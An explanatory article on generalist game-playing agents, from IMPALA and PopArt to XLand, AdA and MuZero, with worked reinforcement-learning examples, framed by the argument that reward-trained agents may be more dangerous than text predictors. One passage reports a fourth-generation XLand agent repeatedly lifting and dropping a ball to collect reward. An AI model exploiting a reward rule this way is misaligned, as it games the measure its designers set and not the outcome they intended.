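# Generalist game-playing agents and the argument that they are more dangerous than language models

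## Game-playing agents and text predictors

A generalist game-playing agent is an AI system that uses one set of neural-network weights to play many games or complete many tasks in simulated worlds. Several writers on AI safety are more worried about such agents than about language models that predict text, especially when the agents learn from reward. They think a system that learns from the results of its own actions is closer to an autonomous machine with goals than a system that learns to continue text other people wrote.

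The term "text predictor" refers to a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Today's leading chatbots start that way but are then trained further using rewards, so they fit neither category cleanly.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat behaviour that led to more reward. For example, in a very small game, the player starts on square 2 of a row of five squares numbered 1 to 5. Square 1 holds a coin worth 1 point and square 5 holds a chest worth 10. The player loses 1 point for every move onto an empty square, and the game ends when the player reaches the coin or the chest.

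At each step the network receives an observation, which here is the number of the square. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, gives one probability to "left" and another to "right", and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The game moves the player and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores the move. These steps repeat until the game ends, and one full run from the starting square is called an episode.

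Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook sets out this loop in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals: the actions, the states on which the agent bases them, and the rewards that define the goal. They treat the reward calculation as outside the agent, even when the agent knows exactly how it works, because the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also warn designers to reward only the outcome they want, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even if it loses the game.

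Training aims at the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. This total is the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the player walks right three times and opens the chest. The rewards are −1, −1 and 10, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return from the start is

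$$G_0 = -1 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.2$$

Walking left to the coin gives a return of 1, so the chest is the better choice. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, which is −1 for a step right and +1 for a step left, so the coin is better. The discount rate therefore determines how distant a reward can be and still affect behaviour, and how much value a reward loses when it is delayed. The textbook chapter includes an exercise about a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discount. The robot never gets better at escaping, because a long wander and a direct route both have a return of exactly 1.

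The chest poses a further difficulty, since the first step towards it costs a point and looks like a mistake. Most reinforcement learning methods deal with this through a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given situation. The quantity that it estimates is the expected return from state $s$ when the player follows policy $\pi$:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

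Squares 2, 3 and 4 have values of 6.2, 8 and 10 for a policy that always walks right, and about 0.78, 1.72 and 5.28 for an untrained policy that picks left or right with equal chance. The board is the same in both cases, but the values differ because they depend on what the player will do next.

The training signal for an action also depends on the learner's later behaviour. After one step right from square 2, the learner can add the reward to the discounted value of square 3 and compare the sum with the value of square 2. For the untrained policy, the sum is −1 + 0.9 × 1.72, or about 0.55, which is less than square 2's value of 0.78. On average, then, early training pushes the policy towards the coin. Once the policy plays squares 3 and 4 somewhat better, the value of square 3 rises above about 2.2, stepping right becomes the better move, and training starts to favour it.

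### Learning from recorded text and recorded play

A text predictor learns from text that already exists. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

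$$L = -\log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Suppose a training text contains "she walked right and opened the chest", and the network gives "chest" a probability of 0.2 after "opened the". The loss is then 1.61 (using natural logarithms). Training adjusts the weights to make "chest" more likely in similar contexts. If its probability rose to 0.25, the loss would fall to 1.39. The network makes its next prediction from the true text, regardless of what it would have written.

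Imitation learning applies this procedure to actions. The data set $D$ holds recorded pairs of a situation $s$ and the action $a^*$ that some player took in it, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)\right]$$

The imitation loss is the same as the text predictor's loss when the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) states that fine-tuning a language model on example answers uses the same loss as its original training and is a case of behavioural cloning, another name for imitation. A text predictor therefore has a policy in the formal sense, so having a policy does not by itself distinguish the dangerous systems from the safe ones.

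The difference shows when the imitation loss stands next to the objective of a typical reinforcement learning method, the policy gradient, which training tries to increase:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,\hat{A}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The factor $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that situation. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, observe that imitation is the special case in which the examples come from a fixed data set and the advantage is 1 for every recorded action. *GFT* (2026), another paper on fine-tuning language models, notes that imitation averages over an expert's data, while reinforcement learning averages over what the current policy produces.

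The distinction holds despite the shared algebra, because an advantage that always equals 1 carries no information about consequences. Suppose a recorded player in the coin-and-chest game went left from square 2. An imitation learner raises the probability of "left" by the same amount even if the move lost that player fifty points. A text predictor trained on a written account of the game also raises the probability of the word "left" in that sentence, whatever the move earned. A reinforcement learner makes its own moves, and the probability of each move rises or falls depending on the reward that follows. If someone swapped the coin and the chest, the reinforcement learner's training signal would change with the next episode, while the other two would keep learning the old route until somebody collected new data.

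An imitation learner can still get information about outcomes from its data. Decision Transformer, a 2021 method, labels each recorded action with the return that followed, so that a user can later ask for high-scoring play. However, it can only select from recorded behaviour and does not explore.

*On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to explain the practical weaknesses of reinforcement learning and imitation. Reinforcement learning is like playing alone without a coach. The learner gets feedback on its own games, but only once per game and without learning which moves mattered. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but are made in positions a novice rarely reaches. An imitator that makes an early mistake can end up in a situation absent from its data, make a worse mistake there, and move even further from the situations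 it learned from.

The company favours a hybrid method called on-policy distillation, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, including the Qwen3 language model team. A small language model writes its own answers, and a stronger model grades each token by how likely the stronger model would have been to write it. In one of the company's examples, the small model does arithmetic about ice cubes in a frying pan and overlooks that they melt. The grading penalises the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the text before it. The small model therefore learns from its own actions but not from their results, since its score measures only how closely it resembles the stronger model. Of the signals described here, only the reward in reinforcement learning measures results.

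### Three senses of "general"

"General" has at least three meanings in work on game agents, and a system can be general in one sense without the others. It can mean that one learning algorithm masters many games with fresh training for each, that one set of weights plays many games, or that a system is competent at games that were not in its training. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a September 2026 survey by Luo, Li and colleagues, distinguishes reusing an algorithm from sharing weights, and treats transfer to an unseen game as "an additional test" that a system with shared weights does not automatically pass.

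AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is general in its algorithm. Starting from the basic rules, it learned to beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go. But it trained separately on each game and could not learn another without starting again, as DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges. Its successor MuZero, which unlike AlphaZero has to learn how each game works, also needs fresh training for every game. Luo and colleagues put DreamerV3 in the same class. It uses one training configuration for more than 150 tasks but ends up with a separate policy for each.

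Gato, which DeepMind built in 2022 by imitation, is one of the survey's examples of shared weights. A single network plays Atari games, controls robots and produces language. How well such a network would play a new game is a separate question, and some tests of this allow extra training. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned 41 Atari games, and researchers tested it on five others after fine-tuning it on them. Performance with no further training is called "zero-shot". Some systems fall between zero-shot play and fine-tuning because they adapt during the test, for example by looking up demonstrations of the new game, while their weights stay fixed.

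The survey's table of training settings leaves out XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D world from 2021, but its criteria are easy to apply there. The XLand agents learned from reward and used one set of weights across a huge range of games. They then played games that DeepMind had kept out of their training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. Unlike AlphaZero, they therefore have a claim to generality in the sense of playing unseen games.

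The strength of that claim depends on what was new. Luo and colleagues distinguish between a new map, which changes the layout, a new mode, which can change the rules or opponents within the same game, and a new game, which may also change the controls. A trained policy can fail even in a new mode, as Atari experiments showed in 2018. But a new game may require little more than the navigation and object handling the agent already knows. XLand's unseen games had new goals and terrain but kept the same body and simulated physics, which is a bigger change than a new map but a much smaller one than going from chess to driving.

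Later evidence also points to limits on transfer. The survey describes a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested 120 training configurations, varying the amount of gameplay data, the diversity of game worlds and the model size. Greater diversity helped in related worlds but did little in distant ones. Skill with the controls carried over more widely than knowledge of any particular world.

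### Why researchers use games

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of attempts, and games make them easy to provide. A simulated player that fails can simply be restarted, many copies of the game can run at once, and the software computes the score, so nobody has to judge the play. Each agent in the last generation of XLand training took 200 billion steps, which would take a person more than six thousand years at one step a second. Training examples for text prediction are also easy to obtain, because every document already shows what comes next at each point in the text.

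The advantage shrinks when one agent has to learn many commercial games. Luo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning works well where rewards, legal actions and repeated access to the game are available, but that designing rewards and gathering fresh play take a lot of effort across many games. Training on recordings of human play avoids this, but the agent then has to learn by imitation. For XLand, DeepMind kept the reward and used a program to generate each game together with its scoring rule.

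## Training one network on many games by reward

When one network is trained by reinforcement learning on dozens of games, the game with the biggest scores tends to have the most influence on its weights. Between 2018 and 2023, DeepMind worked on this problem and two others. There were too few games for an agent to learn anything general, and a trained agent had no way to work out rules it had not seen before.

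### Interference between games

Reinforcement learning methods of the time could need a billion frames of play and several days to master one game, so training on dozens at once was impractical. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by separating playing from learning. Programs called actors each run their own copy of a game with their own copy of the network. Each actor plays a fixed number of steps, then sends a central program, the learner, a record of the observations, actions and rewards, along with the probability of each action under the actor's copy of the network. The learner updates the network from many records at once, and each actor fetches the latest weights before playing again. At full scale this handled 250,000 frames a second, more than thirty times the speed of the standard method on a single machine. To train on several games, the researchers gave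 each game its own share of the actors, and the network received no label identifying the game.

The drawback is delay. The learner keeps changing the policy while the actors play, so each record shows the behaviour of a slightly older policy. IMPALA corrects for this with a method called V-trace, which gives each recorded step a weight. The weight compares the current policy $\pi$ with the older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that chose the action:

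$$w_t = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)$$

V-trace then works backwards through the record to estimate the return. With the settings that did best in testing, the estimate is

$$\hat{G}_t = V(s_t) + w_t\left(R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat{G}_{t+1} - V(s_t)\right)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the network's value estimate, which is also used as the return at the point where the record stops. If the two policies agree, the weight is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary discounted return. If the older policy went left half the time and the current one would do so only a tenth of the time, the weight for going left is 0.2, so only a fifth of the difference between result and expectation counts. The limit of 1 stops an action that has become much more likely from dominating the estimate, but it also biases the estimate towards the older policy.

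The policy update uses the same quantities:

$$\Delta\theta \propto w_t\left(R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat{G}_{t+1} - V(s_t)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The bracketed term estimates the advantage, and the last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. On one maze task, training reached an average score of 229 with the V-trace correction and 95 without it.

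Researchers usually report results on many games as human-normalised scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a reference human's score. On 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D world, one IMPALA network trained on all the tasks averaged 46.5%, slightly above the 44.5% average for separate networks trained on each task. On 57 Atari games, using a single network lowered the mean score from 958% to 177%, and the single network's median score was 59.7%. The DeepMind Lab tasks all use the same camera and way of moving, whereas the Atari games differ in graphics and mechanics.

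Part of the damage came from the way games count points. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, observed that the size of each update grows with the size of the returns. Suppose the return is typically 10, give or take 5, in game A and 10,000, give or take 5,000, in game B. If the value estimates are right on average and the player beats them by one typical deviation in both games, the advantage is 5 in A and 5,000 in B. B then pushes the shared weights a thousand times as strongly as A does, which can overwrite what the network has learned from A.

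The usual remedy was to clip rewards, limiting each one to a small fixed range. But clipping changes the goal. If a game gives 10 points for a pellet and 1,000 for a monster, an agent trained on clipped rewards may have no reason to prefer the monster. Clipping also leaves a large difference in total reward between games that give rewards constantly and games that give only one.

PopArt rescales the returns instead. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) had introduced the technique for single tasks, and Hessel and colleagues extended it to many games at once. For each game $i$ the learner keeps a running mean $\mu_i$ of the returns and a running mean $\nu_i$ of their squares, and from these it calculates their spread $\sigma_i$:

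$$\mu_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu_i + \beta G, \qquad \nu_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu_i + \beta G^2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\nu_i - \mu_i^2}$$

The constant $\beta$, which was 0.0003 in the experiments, determines how fast old returns fade from the averages. The network has one value output $n_i(s)$ for each game, which predicts the return in rescaled units. In points, the prediction is $\sigma_i n_i(s) + \mu_i$. The policy update becomes

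$$\Delta\theta \propto \left(\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In the example, the player's return is 15 in A and 15,000 in B. After rescaling, both are 1. The network predicted an average result in each game, so both value outputs are 0, and the two games now affect the network's training equally.

The averages shift as the player improves, and this would corrupt the value outputs if nothing else changed. Suppose that in game B the mean rises from 10,000 to 12,000 and the spread from 5,000 to 6,000. An output of 1 used to mean 15,000 points and would suddenly mean 18,000. PopArt avoids this by adjusting the last layer of the value network whenever a game's averages change. It multiplies that game's weights $\mathbf{w}$ by $k$, the ratio of the old spread to the new one, and corrects the offset $b$ for the shift in the mean:

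$$k = \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = k\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = k\,b_{\text{old}} - \frac{\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

The output of 1 becomes 0.5, which still means 15,000 points. Only the value outputs require knowing which game is running, and the agent does not need them after training.

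The table gives the median human-normalised scores on the 57 Atari games. With human starts, each test game begins from a position that a human player had reached.

| Network | Clipped rewards, random starts | Clipped rewards, human starts | Full rewards, random starts | Full rewards, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 101.5% | 107.0% | 93.7% |

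Without reward clipping, plain IMPALA learned almost nothing on at least half the games. A version with separate value outputs but no rescaling did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain came from the rescaling. Hessel and colleagues believed theirs was the first single network to pass the human median across all 57 games.

A network could fail completely on 28 of the 57 games and still achieve a median above 100%. Training the network took 11.4 billion frames, as many as 57 separate copies of DQN, an older DeepMind game player, would have used in total. The full experiment used more, because the researchers trained 24 networks side by side to find good settings, and the 11.4 billion frames cover only one of them.

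DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) beat the human baseline on all 57 games, but with separately trained weights for each. Like AlphaZero, it is a general algorithm, so its success is little evidence of whether one network can hold many skills. It also needed a lot of data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames of a game with those of a more efficient successor, MEME, after 200 million. MEME scored higher on Asterix, with about 862,000 points to 763,000, but much lower on Alien, with about 41,000 to 253,000.

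### The supply of tasks

Rescaling lets one network learn 57 games, but 57 is a small sample for learning to play games in general. DeepMind described the shortage of training tasks as a major reason reinforcement learning agents had not adapted to new games. Its solution was XLand, which *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. Each XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players.

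A program builds the world from tiles on a rectangular grid, with ramps between floors of different heights. It then adds movable cubes, pyramids, spheres and slabs in black, purple or yellow. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object in place for five seconds, and the tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point.

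A game consists of one goal for each player. The program writes goals from 212 simple statements, or predicates, which are either true or false at any moment. They use four relations: near, on, seeing and holding. "The black cube is near the purple sphere" is one example, and each statement can also appear in the negative. Statements joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. The reward at each step is 1 if some option is entirely true and 0 otherwise:

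$$r_g(s) = \max_i\ \min_j\ \phi_{ij}(s)$$

Here $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if statement $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$. Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". A player who holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one gets 0 for the first option. If the player can see the opponent, the second option gives 1, and so does the whole goal. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the highest possible score is 900. Hide and seek needs only one statement per player, since the seeker must see the opponent and the hider must not be seen. Goals with up to three options of three statements allow more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games.

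The agent receives a small camera image, its own goal and some information about what it is holding. It does not receive the other players' goals. Only the training procedure uses the agent's reward, so the agent has to compare what it sees with what its goal requires to tell whether it has succeeded.

Co-players are other policies, and their behavior can change the best move. If the goal is to hold a purple or a yellow sphere, an agent on its own should take the nearer one. If a rival takes the purple sphere, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the rival tags players on sight, the agent may have to stay hidden or tag first.

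Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training, because the learner either always succeeds or never does. The system therefore tests each new task first, with ten episodes by the current agent and ten by a policy that moves at random. A task passes if

- the agent seldom gets a very high score,
- the agent usually beats random play by some margin, and
- random play does badly.

The tasks that pass the filter become harder as the agent improves, so the filter acts as an automatic curriculum. During training, the opponents grew stronger and the games more competitive, although nobody had programmed that sequence. In a test of the later stages of training, removing the filter cut performance by about 65%.

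The best thresholds for the filter also change over time, and DeepMind used population-based training to adjust them. Several agents trained at once, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. When one agent clearly outperformed another, the system replaced the weaker agent's weights and settings with the stronger one's, then changed the settings slightly. To compare agents, the system divided each agent's score on a game by the best known score for a trained agent, then ranked that agent's results from worst to best. The better agent had to do at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, so an agent could not win by excelling at half the games and failing the rest.

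The best agent of each population then became the teacher of the next generation. For their first 4 billion steps, new networks learned partly from reward and partly by matching the teacher's action probabilities in situations the new networks had reached themselves. This kind of matching is called on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines later recommended for language models. The best agents from earlier generations also joined the pool of co-players.

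DeepMind trained five generations of agents. Ordinary reward discourages early learners from touching anything, because an agent whose goal already happens to be satisfied can only lose reward by moving things. The first two generations therefore earned $|r_t - r_{t-1}|$, which is 1 whenever the goal becomes satisfied or stops being satisfied. They learned to interact with the world and scored at least once on 91% of test tasks, but they were bad at keeping a goal satisfied, and their normalised score at the 10th percentile was 23%. Three more generations trained on ordinary reward raised these figures to 95% and 82%.

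The network itself has a part designed for goals with several options, which DeepMind called the goal-attentive agent, or GOAT. A memory module first summarises what the agent has seen, without any access to the goal. The goal then selects the relevant information from that summary. The network does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, and estimates how much reward each would bring if the agent concentrated on it. The design relies on the fact that a choice of options is worth at least as much as the best single one:

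$$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(g_i)$$

If the estimate for one option exceeds the estimate for the whole goal, the network switches to that option. In one episode, the agent was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor, which would have satisfied its third option. It then saw a yellow sphere. The estimate for the first option, placing the pyramid near that sphere, rose sharply, and the agent changed course.

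Because the goal enters the network after the memory, someone can also replace it while the agent is playing. Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode in 500 simple tasks. The agent did almost as well as one that had started afresh with the new goal, even though goals never changed mid-episode during training.

### What the XLand agents could and could not do

Over 200 billion training steps, each final-generation agent played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, combined into 3.4 million tasks. The main test used 1,678 combinations of worlds and games that were absent from training, each with seven different co-players. The agent scored at least once on every test task that a human could have solved. This result measures breadth, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough to count.

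DeepMind also wrote 42 tasks by hand. In hide and seek, the final agent ran up a ramp to the far side of a platform, which forced the seeker to go around. Another task rewarded the agent whenever a ball on a slope was off the bottom floor and the agent wasn't holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the ball, collecting reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked its way down, often by pinning it against a wall.

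Some of the behaviour looked like problem-solving. In one world the target stood on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that could not arise in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another task it had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting them near each other. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute until it reached an arrangement that worked, then stopped.

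The agent's stopping is stronger evidence of competence than the ramp, because the agent could not see its reward. The researchers could also tell from its internal activity, with at least 80% balanced accuracy, whether the goal was currently satisfied. The ramp is harder to interpret because the agent may have been looking for a way up, or it may have learned to throw objects around whenever it made no progress. DeepMind described many such behaviours as apparently accidental, though consistent.

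The researchers also built a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate, and both lose if both try to dominate. As training went on, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself, but it tended to dominate versions that had much less training.

The failures show where these habits ran out:

- When a chasm separated the agent from its target, it fell in and could not get out. It needed to build a ramp across, but no world in training had contained a place without an exit.
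- The agent could sometimes build one ramp but failed at tasks that needed several.
- In one task a co-player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent only had to lead it to a particular floor. It never did so. Finding out that the co-player would follow required experiments on another player's behaviour, which the agent did not carry out.

Stooke and colleagues took a selection of the hand-written tasks and trained the agent on each for another 100 million steps, or about half an hour. Its average score rose from 39% of the theoretical maximum to 77%, and it learned to lead an easier version of the co-player that follows it. New networks given the same half hour of training mostly earned no reward. The agent's earlier training was therefore useful beyond its original tasks, but in the harder cases it still needed updates to its weights.

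Soon after publication, one critic objected that the test games were new only in narrow ways, because XLand's physics never changed and its goals used only a simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". The critic added that trying things until something works is less impressive than planning, and that an agent can fairly easily recognise success when the goal is a short formula.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who saw XLand as an early step towards dangerous agents, replied that humans and their ancestors also evolved under a single set of physical laws. He argued that an AI system could be dangerous without discovering new physics or controlling robots. He also expected a network ten times larger, trained for ten times as long, to handle a richer logic of goals fairly well, and offered to bet on it. The critic answered that people have to learn much of how their world works, as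 a Bronze Age smith had to learn about metals, and that a dangerous system would also need to learn such things, including how people behave.

Kokotajlo and the critic were partly arguing about different things. The critic has the better case about what the 2021 agents had achieved, since a hole in the ground was enough to defeat them even though the physics stayed the same. Kokotajlo was mostly arguing about what larger versions would do, which the 2021 results could not settle. DeepMind's next system tested part of his argument by varying the rules.

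### Adapting without retraining

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) extended XLand with production rules, each with a condition and a result. For example, a rule might make a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come near each other, and a purple cube appear. A task can hide a whole rule from the player, or only the objects or the relation involved. The new version contained more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. In many of them, the agent could not know the right action at the start, however well it had been trained.

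The agent, called AdA, therefore gets several attempts. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and a training episode has one to six trials of the same task. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. Unlike the first XLand agents, AdA receives its previous reward as an input, which it can use to identify what worked. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so any improvement has to come from its memory.

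Suppose three pairs of objects look equally promising, only one pair produces the object the agent needs, and a wrong choice makes the trial fail. An agent without memory has a one-in-three chance each time and averages two successes in six trials. An agent that remembers its failures and repeats its first success finds the right pair by the third trial and averages five. Training on reward over the whole episode therefore favours policies that explore early and use what they find. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because slow training of the weights produces a policy that can itself learn quickly.

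AdA's ability to adapt depends heavily on memory. It uses a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to look back over a long record of images, actions and rewards. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a single running summary, could not adapt in these tasks. AdA also did better after receiving a first-person recording of someone solving the task, much as a language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

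AdA's curriculum builds on the XLand filter. One version compares the agent with a policy that does nothing and keeps tasks that meet a set of conditions on the two scores. The other, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of tasks on which the agent seems to have the most left to gain. Some of the time the agent trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise the system tries a new task, which replaces the least useful one in the archive if it looks more useful. The system judges usefulness by the last trial only, because the agent has little left to learn from a task that it fails at first but masters by the end. Both methods greatly improved the agent's performance and how much it learned from each step of play.

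Large networks were hard to train from scratch by reward, so the team again used a teacher. They first trained a network whose Transformer had 23 million parameters (adjustable weights), then used its action probabilities to guide a 265-million-parameter version for the larger network's first 4 billion steps. The method worked for models with more than 500 million parameters, which the team believed were the largest anyone had trained from scratch by reinforcement learning at the time. IMPALA's larger network had 1.6 million parameters. Performance improved with model size, memory length and the variety of training tasks.

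The team then compared AdA with trained human players on 30 hand-written tasks it had not trained on. AdA adapted within a few minutes of play, about as fast as the people did. The comparison covers only the time spent on each new task. AdA had already practised for billions of steps in worlds with the same controls and the same kinds of rule, while the humans brought a lifetime of other experience. The result is good evidence that training by reward can produce fast learning within a family of tasks, but it does not show that AdA could learn an unrelated game as quickly as a person.

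AdA addresses part of the objection to XLand. The rules for what happens when two objects meet now vary from task to task, and the agent can discover them by experiment. But the agent still encounters these new facts in a familiar format, because its body, the basic physics and the form of the rules stay the same.

Later projects have mostly tried to make this kind of training cheaper or its worlds more varied. XLand-MiniGrid, released in 2023, puts AdA's changeable rules into simple grid worlds that run very fast on a graphics chip, so researchers without DeepMind's resources can use them. Kinetix, a 2024 project, trained one agent on tens of millions of generated 2D physics puzzles, and the agent could then solve some human-designed puzzles it had never seen. DeepMind has also developed generated video worlds such as Genie, which could supply training environments that nobody has to program.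 But the 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that more variety may not be enough for skills to transfer to very different games.

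## Learning a model of the world and planning with it

The XLand agents were model-free, meaning their networks turned each observation directly into an action, with no built-in way to try out a move first. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action. It can use the model to plan, by comparing the predicted results of several actions, or to practise without playing the real game.

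The term "world model" covers quite different systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to video generators, learned simulators and models of how an environment changes, and notes that a model only has to capture what is relevant to its purpose. The model in DeepMind's MuZero, for example, does not predict what the next screen will look like.

### How MuZero searches

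AlphaZero looks ahead using a simulator that contains the rules of the game. MuZero has to learn a substitute for those rules by playing. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

- The representation function $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers that summarises the situation.
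- The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The superscripts give the number of simulated steps. Once $h$ has processed the real observations, MuZero can simulate a sequence of moves by applying $g$ repeatedly. Training only requires the hidden state to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies. The hidden state does not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

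MuZero uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search. Before each real move it runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. A simulation starts from the current situation and follows moves already in the tree until it comes to one it has not tried. It then applies $g$ and $f$ once, adds the new situation to the tree and updates its estimates for every move along the path. At each point on the path, the search takes the action with the highest score:

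$$a = \arg\max_a\left[\bar{Q}(s,a) + c(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\right], \qquad c(s) = 1.25 + \log\left(1 + \frac{N(s)+1}{19{,}652}\right)$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried action $a$ in situation $s$, $N(s)$ is the total for all actions there, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy gives the action. $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the action's average return so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The factor $c(s)$ grows slowly with the number of visits and stays close to 1.25 in a short search. The first term favours actions that have led to good results, and the second favours actions that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried.

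The return of an action adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the value at its end. If the path runs for $m$ moves, starting with the action itself, the return is

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \cdots + \gamma^{m-1} r^m + \gamma^m v^m$$

The coin-and-chest game, with its rewards of 1 and 10 and its penalty of 1 per empty square, is small enough to search by hand. The player again starts on square 2, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose the dynamics function has learned the game correctly but the policy is untrained and gives each move a probability of 0.5. The values of squares 2, 3 and 4 are 0.78, 1.72 and 5.28. The example divides average returns by 10 to simplify the arithmetic, whereas MuZero rescales them using the lowest and highest values in the tree. Untried moves count as 0, and the search breaks ties by moving right.

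| Simulation | Score for left | Score for right | Path | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right to square 3 | −1 + 0.9 × 1.72 = 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | Left to the coin | 1 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.50 | Left to the coin | 1 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.60 | Right twice, to square 4 | −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 5.28 = 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.56 | Right three times, to the chest | −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2 |

In the fourth simulation, left has the better average return, 1 against 0.55. But the search has tried left twice and right only once, so right gets the higher score:

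$$\text{left: } 0.1 + 0.5 \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{3} \times 1.25 = 0.46, \qquad \text{right: } 0.055 + 0.5 \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \times 1.25 = 0.60$$

After five simulations, right has three visits and an average return of about 3.04, and left has two visits and an average return of 1. Early in training, MuZero picks its real move with probability proportional to the number of visits, so it goes right 60% of the time. Learning from single steps pushed the same untrained policy towards the coin, but the search favours the chest because it looks far enough ahead to find it.

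### How MuZero learns, and how much the search helps

The search also provides training data. MuZero takes a stored position, runs its model through the next five actions it really took, and compares the predictions at each step with three targets:

- The policy should match the proportions of visits in the search, which in the example are 40% left and 60% right.
- The predicted reward should match the reward the game gave.
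- The value should match the final result in a board game. In Atari it should match a target $z_t$, which combines the next ten real rewards with a later search's estimate.

$$z_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Here $n$ is 10 and $\nu$ is the average return over a whole search. In the worked example it is about 2.2, compared with the network's own estimate of 0.78. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce the total error:

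$$L_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,l^r(R_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

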